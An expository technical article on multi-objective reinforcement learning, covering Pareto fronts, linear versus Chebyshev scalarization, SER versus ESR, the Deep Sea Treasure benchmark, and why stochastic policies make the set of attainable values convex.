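# Linear and nonlinear scalarization in multi-objective reinforcement learning

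## Decision problems with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. In the standard theory, the reward at each step is a single number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many practical problems do not come with a single number to maximize. The operator of a water reservoir wants hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. A doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) argue from cases like these in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that most real decision problems have several objectives. Multi-objective reinforcement learning represents the reward as a vector with one entry per objective.

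To choose how to act, the agent needs a way to rank the vectors. A scalarization function, also called a utility function, provides one by turning each vector into a single number. The simplest is a weighted sum, which assigns a fixed number of points to each unit of electricity and each unit of irrigation water, then adds up the points. Other functions, such as taking the smallest entry or multiplying the entries together, are nonlinear. The choice of function reflects preferences about trade-offs, and it also determines which algorithms work and what kind of behaviour can be optimal.

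### States, policies and returns

The usual model with one reward is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each such step, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, differs only in its reward, which is a vector $\mathbf r(s,a,s')$ of $m$ numbers, one for each objective. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the ordinary process is the case $m=1$.

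A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes the action in each situation, and a stochastic policy draws it at random with given probabilities. Policies also differ in what information they can use. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, including the rewards. Between these are policies that use the current state and the time step but ignore the past. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, call these "Markov" policies, though other authors use that word for stationary policies. A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end.

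Discounting means that a reward $k$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The return vector of a run is the discounted sum of its reward vectors:

$$\mathbf R=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\mathbf r_k .$$

A very small problem shows the arithmetic. It has one state and three actions: A pays (3, 0), B pays (0, 3) and C pays (1, 1). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, adapted it from D. J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and, for the moment, let the process stop after three steps. If the agent takes A, then B, then C, its return vector is

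$$(3,0)+0.9\,(0,3)+0.81\,(1,1)=(3.81,\;3.51).$$

Now take a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between A and B. It has eight equally likely runs. The run A, A, A returns (8.13, 0) and the run A, B, A returns (5.43, 2.70). The average over all eight is (4.065, 4.065), and this average is the value vector of the policy. In general,

$$\mathbf V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf R \mid \pi,\ s_0=s\big],$$

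the expectation of the return vector when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A return vector belongs to a run and a value vector belongs to a policy. In this example not one of the eight runs actually returns the value vector, which will matter as soon as somebody asks which of the two the utility function should score.

We can also compute the same value vector from the policy's occupancy measure, which lists the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. An action taken at step $k$ counts as $\gamma^k$. For the coin-tossing policy, the discounted count of A is half of $1+0.9+0.81$, or 1.355. The count of B is the same, and that of C is zero. Multiplying each count by its action's reward vector and adding the results gives $1.355\,(3,0)+1.355\,(0,3)=(4.065,\,4.065)$, as before. This calculation only multiplies the counts by constants and adds them,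 so the value vector is linear in the occupancy measure. A mixture that follows $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise has the weighted average of their occupancy measures, and therefore the weighted average of their value vectors, $p\mathbf V^{\pi_1}+(1-p)\mathbf V^{\pi_2}$.

### The Bellman equation with one reward

With a single reward, the value of a state under a stationary policy satisfies a recursion that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

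$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. For the best achievable value $V^*$ the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

Most of the standard algorithms rest on these two lines, which make it possible to improve a policy one state at a time. At a given state, one computes the right-hand side for each action using the current values and switches to a better action if there is one. The switch raises the value of that state and cannot lower the value of any other, because the other values depend on it only through sums with non-negative coefficients. When no such switch is left, the policy is optimal, even though the algorithm never compared whole policies.

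The optimal policy also has a very simple form. Roijers and colleagues restate the classical theorem: in any such problem with discounted, additive rewards and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and it is optimal from every state at once. It is easy to see why randomness does not help, since a coin toss between two actions is worth the average of the two, and the average is never more than the better one. Memory does not help either. The rewards already in hand add the same amount to every possible continuation, so they cannot change which continuation is best. (The second argument depends on adding things up, and it is the one that nonlinear scalarization undoes.)

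Feinstein and colleagues prove that the recursion for a *fixed* policy also holds for value vectors, with each objective satisfying its own copy of the equation. One can therefore still evaluate a policy step by step. The maximum does not carry over, because neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) is larger than the other.

### Pareto fronts, and the policies one allows

Some value vectors can be compared without scalarization. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value vector is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies, or of their value vectors, that no available policy dominates. If the utility of a value vector increases whenever one objective rises and none falls, which is a weak requirement, a dominated policy can never have the highest utility, so we can discard it without knowing more about the utility function.

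The word "available" in that definition does a lot of work. Let the one-state problem run forever, still with $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking A has the value (30, 0), always taking B has (0, 30), and always taking C has (10, 10). None of these dominates another, so among deterministic stationary policies all three are on the front. But suppose the policy may vary with time. An agent that alternates between A and B, starting with A, gets

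$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx(15.8,\;14.2),$$

which beats C in both objectives. The same holds for every $\gamma$ above 0.5. A mixture that tosses one coin at the start, and then takes A forever or B forever, has the value (15, 15) and beats C too. C was Pareto optimal only because its rivals were not allowed to compete.

Varying the action over time cannot always replace randomization. In an example that Feinstein and colleagues take from earlier work by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, only the first action matters. Going left brings a stream of costs in one objective, and going right brings an equal stream in the other. With $\gamma=0.9$, the deterministic policies have discounted costs of (9, 0) or (0, 9), while choosing by a fair coin toss gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5). This result is Pareto optimal, and no deterministic policy can achieve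 it, even with memory. Whether randomizing is acceptable depends on the application. Roijers and colleagues mention clinical treatment as a case where it may be inappropriate.

The second set of policies that recurs in this literature is the convex hull, which contains every policy that scores highest under at least one weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1. (In geometry, the term means the smallest convex region around a set of points.) Every policy on the convex hull is Pareto optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum. Some Pareto optimal policies may not be on the convex hull, however. In the one-state problem, always-A, always-B and always-C score $30w_1$, $30w_2$ and 10. At least one of the weights is a half or more, so A or B always scores at least 15, and no weights select C. Among the deterministic stationary policies, C is therefore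 on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull. This causes more trouble in problems like Deep Sea Treasure, where good compromises are missing from the convex hull.

Dominance also suggests a repair for the Bellman equation, which is to keep the set of all undominated vectors attainable from each state instead of one best number. The recursion works backwards from the last step. For each action, it takes one vector from each possible next state's set, averages these vectors using the transition probabilities and adds the immediate reward. It does this for every combination of vectors and discards the dominated results. White proposed this recursion in 1982, and a good deal of later work relies on it. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that it is wrong in general, using a process with two states, two actions in each state and three successive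 decisions. The process has 64 deterministic policies that depend on the state and the time. From one of the starting states, a search through all 64 finds six undominated value vectors, whereas the recursion produces thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the policies attains.

The error arises because the recursion chooses a continuation separately for each next state. Two different next states can lead to the same state one step later, and their continuations may call for different actions there. An agent can follow both only if it remembers which state it came from. With one reward, this conflict never arises, because the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. Mifrani proves that White's equations are correct if policies may depend on past states. They are also correct without such policies if transitions are deterministic or if there are at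 most two decisions to take. Bellman's recursion therefore has a version for vector rewards, but it produces a set of trade-offs, and sometimes that set is for a wider class of policies than the user had in mind.

### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

To get a single ranking of policies one applies a utility function $u$. With chance in the problem, there are two places to apply it:

$$\text{SER:}\quad u\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf R]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf R)\big].$$

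The scalarized expected return (SER) is the score of the value vector, which is the average of the return vectors over runs. The expected scalarized return (ESR) is the average of the scores that $u$ gives to each run's return vector. For the coin-tossing policy above, SER depends on $u$ only at (4.065, 4.065), while ESR depends on $u$ at the eight return vectors that can occur. When $u$ is nonlinear, SER and ESR can rank policies in opposite orders.

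Work on decision processes with vector rewards predates these names and goes back at least to the 1970s. Viswanathan, Aggarwal and Nair published a linear programming method in 1977, and White later observed that deterministic policies that vary over time can dominate stationary ones. For decades, authors mostly scored the value vector without mentioning the alternative. Roijers and colleagues presented both formulas together in their survey and named them. They knew of no work on MOMDPs that used ESR, even though it seemed to them the better fit for many real tasks. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives essentially the same two definitions and still describes ESR as badly understudied in reinforcement learning. Hayes and colleagues note in the 2021 preprint of their guide that ESR is the more common criterion in game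 theory.

### Why a weighted sum changes nothing

For one family of utility functions the choice between SER and ESR is empty. Let $u(\mathbf x)=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$, the sum of the entries of $\mathbf x$ with fixed weights $\mathbf w$. Then

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbb E[\mathbf R]=\mathbb E[\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf R]$$
$$\mathbb E[\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf R]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r_k)\Big].$$

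In the upper line, the weights move inside the expectation, which shows that SER equals ESR. In the lower line, they move inside the sum over time, which gives the ordinary reinforcement learning objective with the single reward $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r$. Both steps use linearity, but with a nonlinear function, either step can fail in a given problem while the other still holds.

If the objectives are combined in a weighted sum with known weights, the problem reduces to one with a single objective. The agent can convert each reward vector into a number as it arrives and run any standard algorithm, and the classical theorem guarantees a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every state. Roijers and colleagues relate this to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one scalar signal. They take the hypothesis to imply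 that one can always choose a scalarization and then construct an ordinary decision process whose expected return equals the scalarized value. For a weighted sum, that construction is trivial. The vectors may still be worth keeping if the weights are unknown at planning time. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals whose prices change daily. A planner can compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price vector, then look up the right policy each morning.

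With a nonlinear $u$, the utility of the total reward can differ from the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards, even when nothing is random. The survey demonstrates this with the Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a vector by minus its largest weighted distance from a reference point. (The survey also includes a very small correction term, which makes no difference here.) With reference point (3, 3), weights of one half and no discounting, an agent that takes B and then A in the one-state problem collects (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total is (3, 3), which gets the best possible score, 0. Taking C twice gives a total of (2, 2), which scores −0.5. But if each reward is scored separately, B and then A gets −1.5 per step, or −3 in all, while C twice gets −1 per step, or −2 in all. An agent that applied $u$ to each reward as it came in would therefore choose C twice, the worse plan.

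The argument that memory is useless also fails. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a function that takes the smaller of the two reward totals. Suppose it scores finished runs, and the agent's last decision is between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If the agent has collected (3, 3) so far, the first option ends at (7, 7) and scores 7, while the second ends at (3, 8) and scores 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the first ends at (9, 4) and scores 4, while the second ends at (5, 5) and scores 5. The state is the same in both cases, but the better choice depends on the accrued reward, which is the reward vector collected up to that point.

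A standard remedy under ESR, which Vamplew and colleagues also recommend, is to add the accrued reward to the state. The agent then knows its running totals (and the time step, where discounting or a deadline makes it relevant), so it can receive the whole score $u(\mathbf R)$ as a single ordinary reward at the end of the run, and the Bellman equation holds again. However, each original state becomes a separate state for every set of totals the agent can have on reaching it, and Roijers and colleagues warn that the resulting problem may be too large to solve.

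## Deep Sea Treasure: the policies a weighted sum cannot find

No weighted sum selects action C in the one-state problem, but little is lost, because an agent that alternates between A and B does better than C in both objectives. The loss is greater in Deep Sea Treasure, where a weighted sum can select only two of the ten Pareto optimal outcomes for deterministic policies. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues introduced the problem in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). They argued that a learning system should approximate the whole front, and supported the argument with test problems whose fronts are known. Deep Sea Treasure has since become one of the most common benchmarks in the field.

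### The rules and the ten outcomes

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 cells. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge or the seabed leaves it where it is. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more valuable ones are farther away. The reward has two entries, treasure and time. The time entry is −1 at every step. The treasure entry is zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, which ends the run. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* that the submarine can reach only 60 cells, so the problem has just 240 combinations of state and action.

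*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) uses the original treasure values of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The shortest paths to them take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps. These step counts fit the discounted returns that Shah and Jeewa (2025) report in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. For example, their return of (1.62, −2.709) at $\gamma=0.9$ fits the three-step path to the treasure worth 2. The treasure is discounted to $2 \times 0.9^2$, and the time cost is $1+0.9+0.81$ (the last reported digit is off by one through rounding). Each treasure is worth more than any nearer one, so without discounting none of the ten shortest paths dominates another.

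Nothing in the problem is random, so a deterministic policy produces the same run every time. Its return vector equals its value vector, so SER and ESR agree for such policies. Memory doesn't add anything, since a deterministic policy with memory still follows a single path that ends at one of the ten treasures or never ends.

### One switch and eight losers

Let $w$ be the weight on treasure and $1-w$ the weight on time. Without discounting, a treasure worth $T$ that takes $n$ steps scores

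$$wT-(1-w)\,n .$$

The nearest treasure scores $w-(1-w)$ and the farthest scores $124w-19(1-w)$. The two are equal when $123w=18(1-w)$, which gives $w=18/141\approx 0.128$. The nearest treasure scores higher than the farthest only when $w$ is below this value.

No weight makes any of the other eight treasures optimal. Dividing the score by $w$ gives $T-cn$, where $c=(1-w)/w$ is the amount of treasure subtracted for each step. The optimal choice switches between the remaining two treasures at $c=123/18$, or about 6.83.

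| Treasure | Steps | Score at $w=18/141$ | Beats the nearest if a step costs less than | Beats the farthest if a step costs more than |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | −0.74 | – | 6.83 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.36 | 0.50 | 7.63 |
| 3 | 5 | −3.98 | 0.50 | 8.64 |
| 5 | 7 | −5.47 | 0.67 | 9.92 |
| 8 | 8 | −5.96 | 1.00 | 10.55 |
| 16 | 9 | −5.81 | 1.88 | 10.80 |
| 24 | 13 | −8.28 | 1.92 | 16.67 |
| 50 | 14 | −5.83 | 3.77 | 14.80 |
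| 74 | 17 | −5.38 | 4.56 | 25.00 |
| 124 | 19 | −0.74 | 6.83 | – |

No weighted sum ranks the treasure worth 74 above both the nearest and the farthest treasure. Stopping there instead of going on to the farthest one saves two steps but gives up 50 units of treasure, so it scores higher only if the penalty per step is more than 25 units. Going there instead of stopping at the nearest treasure takes 16 extra steps for 73 extra units, so it scores higher only if the penalty is less than 4.56. No penalty satisfies both conditions, and the same conflict appears in every row between the first and the last.

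A captain could reasonably want one of these eight outcomes. One with air for 17 steps should go for the treasure worth 74, while one who needs at least 50 units as soon as possible should go for the treasure worth 50. Neither preference is equivalent to a constant penalty per step.

### A line against the set of outcomes

The reason is geometric and applies to any problem. If we plot the ten outcomes with the time score $-n$ on the horizontal axis and treasure on the vertical axis, better outcomes lie up and to the right. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Higher sums correspond to parallel lines farther up and to the right. If we start with one of these lines beyond all the points and slide it back towards them without turning it, the first point it touches has the highest weighted sum. With three objectives the line becomes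 a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

Now draw the segment that joins the nearest and the farthest treasure. Where it passes 17 steps, its height is 110.3, so the treasure worth 74 lies about 36 units below it. Along a segment the weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so no point on it scores more than the better of its two ends. The point on the segment directly above 74 takes the same time and has more treasure, so it scores more than 74 whenever treasure has any weight. One of the two ends must then score more than 74 as well, and the sliding line touches that end first, however steep it is. (If treasure has no weight at all, only time counts and the nearest treasure wins.)

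A front is usually called convex if the region below and to the left of it is convex, so that the front bulges outward. Dented parts are called concave or non-convex. These terms cause confusion about Deep Sea Treasure. Van Moffaert and colleagues call its front entirely concave, but the treasures worth 16 and 50 both lie above the segment that joins their immediate neighbours. A weighted sum still misses these local bulges, because the segment joining the treasures worth 1 and 124 passes far above both. Cassimon and colleagues count three points with local concavities, but this count does not determine how many points a weighted sum can find. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes the front as strictly convex, on the grounds that treasure values grow exponentially with distance. Such growth makes treasure a convex function of the number of steps, but the region under its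 graph, which determines whether the front is convex, is not convex.

### Why more weights do not help

A finer grid of weights locates the switch more precisely but finds no other policies. Changing the units, for example by counting treasure in hundreds, moves the switch to a different $w$, but it is still between the same two treasures.

Experiments with learning agents match the arithmetic. Van Moffaert and colleagues trained agents with eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Discounting reduces the farthest treasure to 18.61 and its time penalty to 8.65, which moves the switch to $w\approx 0.30$. The four weights from 0 to 0.3 should therefore lead to the nearest treasure and the other seven to the farthest. The agents did exactly this, and found no other treasure in any of 50 trials. Shah and Jeewa ran a similar experiment with current software and up to 400,000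 training steps per weight, and weighted sums led to the same two outcomes.

More advanced algorithms that rely on weighted sums have the same limitation. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) tested two strong methods of this kind in *Divide and Conquer*, and both left gaps in the front. They paired their own method, which uses a nonlinear score, with three learning algorithms, and it consistently recovered the complete front with two of them.

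Shah and Jeewa also tested Pareto Q-learning, which keeps sets of undominated vectors instead of scalarizing. They report that it found nine of the ten outcomes, missing only the treasure worth 24. That treasure is not Pareto optimal at $\gamma=0.9$, because it returns (6.78, −7.46) while the treasure worth 16 returns (6.89, −6.13), which is better in both objectives. The algorithm therefore found all nine Pareto optimal outcomes.

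No weighted sum of the two given signals can send the submarine to the treasure worth 74, but another single reward can. If the designer gives a reward of 1,000 for that treasure and nothing for the others, an ordinary learning algorithm will learn to send the submarine there. But the designer has to know in advance which outcome they want and write a new reward for each one.

### Uneven results on convex fronts

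Optimization researchers knew about this limitation long before Deep Sea Treasure. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) call it well known that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only if the front is convex, and they give a geometrical argument for it. They also point out that evenly spaced weights usually don't produce evenly spaced solutions, even when the front is convex.

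The sliding line also explains this. Each weight sets the slope of the line, and on a smooth convex front the line first touches where the front has the same slope. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a narrow range of weights covers a long stretch. At a sharp corner, lines of many different slopes touch the same point, so a wide range of weights returns the same solution.

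A modified version of Deep Sea Treasure makes a good example. Several researchers have replaced the treasure values to make the front convex, and *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists one such set. The nearest treasure is worth 0.7, the next four are worth 8.2, 11.5, 14.0 and 15.1, and the five farthest are worth 16.1, 19.6, 20.3, 22.4 and 23.7. With the same step counts and no discounting, every one of these treasures is now best, or tied for best, at some weight. Eleven evenly spaced weights still do a poor job of finding them:

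| Weight on treasure | Best treasure |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 and 16.1 (tie) |
| 0.6 | 22.4 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 23.7 |

Seven of the eleven weights return one of the two extremes, and the treasures worth 14.0, 19.6 and 20.3 never appear. Six of the eight intermediate treasures are optimal, alone or tied, only at weights between about 0.44 and 0.61, and most of the grid lies outside that range. Adding weights helps here if they are well placed, but placing them well requires knowing the shape of the front.

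One response is to choose the weights more carefully. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) compares several ways to sample them with less redundancy. Another response is to change the test problem. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a map designed so that, at a discount factor of 0.95, each treasure is optimal for about a tenth of the weights. This map is convenient for testing weighted-sum algorithms, but it removes both difficulties from the benchmark. The choice of map is easy to overlook because MO-Gymnasium's *Deep Sea Treasure*, the version in a standard software library, loads a convex map unless the user asks for another.

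### A corner instead of a line

The Chebyshev scalarization can reach into a dent. It needs a reference point $\mathbf z$ that is at least as good as every outcome in each objective, and a positive weight $\lambda_i$ for each objective. The score of a vector $\mathbf v$ is

$$u(\mathbf v)=-\max_i\ \lambda_i\,(z_i-v_i).$$

Each difference $z_i-v_i$ is the shortfall in one objective, and only the largest weighted shortfall counts. Unlike in a weighted sum, extra treasure cannot make up for a large time penalty.

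For Deep Sea Treasure, suppose the reference point is (124, −1), the largest treasure and the shortest time, and the weights are 1/50 for treasure and 1/16 for time. The treasure worth 74 falls short by 50 in value and 16 steps in time, so both weighted shortfalls are 1 and its score is −1. The farthest treasure falls short only in time, by 18 steps, so it scores −18/16, or −1.125. The treasure worth 50 scores −1.48, the nearest scores −2.46, and the remaining six score between −2 and −2.44. The treasure worth 74 therefore has the highest score, although no weighted sum could select it.

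In the plot, the outcomes that score at least −1 are those with 74 or more units of treasure and 17 or fewer steps. They fill a region with a right-angled corner at (74, −17). The highest-scoring outcome is the first one the region reaches as its corner moves from the reference point, going left by 50 units of treasure for every 16 steps it goes down. The weights determine the direction of this movement. Because the region has a corner, it can first reach an outcome that lies well below the line segment between two others.

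The weights in this example follow a general rule. For any Pareto optimal vector $\mathbf v$ that falls short of the reference point in every objective, set $\lambda_i=1/(z_i-v_i)$. All its weighted shortfalls are then 1. Another outcome can match or beat this score only if its shortfall is no larger in any objective, and so it is at least as good as $\mathbf v$ in all of them. Since $\mathbf v$ is Pareto optimal, the only such outcome is $\mathbf v$ itself. Chebyshev scalarization can therefore select every Pareto optimal point, whatever the shape of the front. To include the extreme points, the reference point must lie slightly beyond the best value in each objective. Van Moffaert and colleagues ensure this by adding a small constant to the best values found so far.

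Someone still has to choose the weights, and evenly spaced weights are again a poor choice. With the reference point (124, −1), no discounting and weights that add up to 1, any weight on treasure of 0.3 or more selects the farthest treasure. Part of the problem is scale, since the treasures differ by up to 123 and the step counts by only up to 18. Röpke and colleagues correct for this by dividing each objective by its range. If we do the same here, equal weights select the treasure worth 50, near the middle of the front. Rescaling cannot make a weighted sum select that treasure.

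Chebyshev scalarization can also fail to distinguish a good outcome from a slightly worse one. Suppose the weights are 1/74 for treasure and 1/14 for time. The treasure worth 50 then scores −1, because its weighted shortfall is 1 in treasure and only 13/14 in time. If the submarine first wastes a step by bumping into the edge of the grid, the weighted shortfall in time rises to 14/14 and the score is still −1. No other treasure scores as well, so the direct route and the longer one tie for first place. The longer route is "weakly" Pareto optimal, which means that no outcome is better in both objectives, but the direct route dominates it in the ordinary sense.

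The usual remedy is to subtract a small multiple $\rho$ of the sum of the weighted shortfalls. The direct route then wins, and in general the winner is Pareto optimal. But the extra term is a weighted sum, so if $\rho$ is too large, some Pareto-optimal policies again cannot be found. In the earlier example, with weights 1/50 and 1/16, the treasure worth 74 scores $-1-2\rho$ and the farthest scores $-1.125-1.125\rho$, so the farthest treasure wins again once $\rho$ exceeds 1/7.

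All of this concerns ranking complete outcomes. An algorithm that applies the Chebyshev score to its estimates at every step can do much worse, and the one Shah and Jeewa tested ended up with only three of the outcomes.

### The restriction to deterministic policies

The eight missing outcomes are Pareto optimal only among deterministic policies. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* includes this condition when it restates the 2008 result: linear scalarization cannot find *deterministic* policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. Röpke and colleagues give safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to insist on such policies, and medical treatment protocols as an example. Suppose the submarine may instead choose its destination at random before it sets off. If it picks the farthest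 treasure with probability 8/9 and the nearest otherwise, it takes an average of 17 steps and brings back an average of 110.3 units. On average, it therefore dominates the policy that always goes to the 74-unit treasure, although each dive brings back either 124 units or 1.

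## A two-state problem: how random choice makes the front convex

The submarine did better on average than the 74-unit treasure by choosing its destination at random before the dive. An agent can instead make a new random choice at every step, with no memory of earlier ones, and this is enough to make the front convex. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their running example, which we can solve by hand, has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$.

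### Four deterministic policies

The reward vectors are:

| | Action $a_0$ | Action $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_0$ | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| State $s_1$ | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Whatever the agent does, it stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise moves to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. If a policy earns $\mathbf r_0$ per visit to $s_0$ and $\mathbf r_1$ per visit to $s_1$, the Bellman equations are

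$$\mathbf V(s_0)=\mathbf r_0+\tfrac14\big(\mathbf V(s_0)+\mathbf V(s_1)\big),\qquad \mathbf V(s_1)=\mathbf r_1+\tfrac14\big(\mathbf V(s_0)+\mathbf V(s_1)\big).$$

Adding them gives $\mathbf V(s_0)+\mathbf V(s_1)=2(\mathbf r_0+\mathbf r_1)$, and substituting this back gives

$$\mathbf V(s_0)=1.5\,\mathbf r_0+0.5\,\mathbf r_1 .$$

The coefficients are discounted numbers of visits. An agent that starts in $s_0$ visits $s_0$ 1.5 times and $s_1$ half a time, under every policy. The four deterministic stationary policies therefore have these values, where $w$ is the weight on the first objective and $1-w$ the weight on the second:

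| Action in $s_0$ | Action in $s_1$ | Value from $s_0$ | Highest weighted sum when |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $a_1$ | (4, 8.5) | $w\le 1/6$ |
| $a_0$ | $a_0$ | (6.5, 8) | $1/6\le w\le 1/2$ |
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | (10, 2.5) | never |
| $a_1$ | $a_0$ | (12.5, 2) | $w\ge 1/2$ |

None of the four dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal among deterministic stationary policies. But as with the eight missing treasures, no weight $w$ makes the policy worth (10, 2.5) the best choice. It scores higher than (12.5, 2) only if $w$ is below 1/6, and higher than (6.5, 8) only if $w$ is above 11/18.

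### Adding random choice

Now let the agent take $a_0$ with probability $p$ in $s_0$ and with probability $q$ in $s_1$. Its expected rewards per visit are $(5-4p,\ 1+4p)$ and $(5+5q,\ 2-q)$, so its value from $s_0$ is

$$(10-6p+2.5q,\ \ 2.5+6p-0.5q).$$

As $p$ and $q$ vary between 0 and 1, these values fill a parallelogram with the four deterministic policies at its corners. The corner at (10, 2.5) is no longer on the Pareto front. An agent that always takes $a_0$ in $s_1$, and takes it in $s_0$ with probability 5/12, has the value (10, 4.5), which is the same in the first objective and 2 higher in the second. If the agent lowers the probability in $s_0$ to 1/3, the value is (10.5, 4), which is better than (10, 2.5) in both objectives.

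The new Pareto front consists of two edges of the parallelogram. Along the edge from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8), the agent always takes $a_0$ in $s_0$ and randomizes in $s_1$. Along the edge from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2), it always takes $a_0$ in $s_1$ and randomizes in $s_0$. Deterministic stationary policies reach only the three corners of this front.

### Why the set of values is always convex

In this example the value is a linear function of the action probabilities, because actions do not affect where the agent goes next. In most problems they do, so changing one probability also changes how often the agent visits other states. The values still form a convex set, which can be shown using the occupancy measure.

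Let $x(s,a)$ be the entry of the occupancy measure for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution over starting states. For every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a).$$

The left side counts visits to $s'$. The right side counts the ways to get there, which are to start in $s'$ or to arrive from some state one step earlier. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To recover the policy, divide $x(s,a)$ by the total count for state $s$, which gives the probability of taking $a$ there. (In states with a total of zero, the policy can do anything.)

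The equations are linear, so if two occupancy measures satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does as well. That average is therefore the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. Since the value vector is linear in the occupancy measure, the value of this policy is the same weighted average of the two policies' values. This makes every point on the segment between two attainable values attainable, so the set of attainable values is convex.

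The probabilities in the resulting policy can differ from the averaging weights. Suppose one policy makes three discounted visits to a state and takes $a_0$ there, while another makes one visit and takes $a_1$. Averaging their occupancy measures equally gives 1.5 uses of $a_0$ and 0.5 of $a_1$, so the resulting stationary policy takes $a_0$ there with probability 3/4.

Lu and colleagues prove in general that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set, for each starting state and for any fixed distribution over starting states (Proposition 3). Their Proposition 4 includes the familiar fact that maximizing a weighted sum with strictly positive weights gives a Pareto optimal policy. It adds the converse, that every Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and not all zero. The converse fails for deterministic policies, but it holds here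 because the set of value vectors is convex, so each Pareto optimal point lies on a line that has the whole set on one side. The first statement requires strictly positive weights because a zero weight ignores an objective, which lets a dominated policy tie for the maximum.

L. C. M. Kallenberg proved in 1983 that occupancy measures form a convex set, and Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) includes the theorem. Both worked on control problems in which an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping others within limits. Lu and colleagues credit this earlier work and use Kallenberg's theorem in a second proof of Proposition 3. Their first proof works directly with policies. It shows that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, positive or negative, then small changes to it in several states at once can move its value in any direction. A series of such changes can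 then move the value along the straight line from one value to another.

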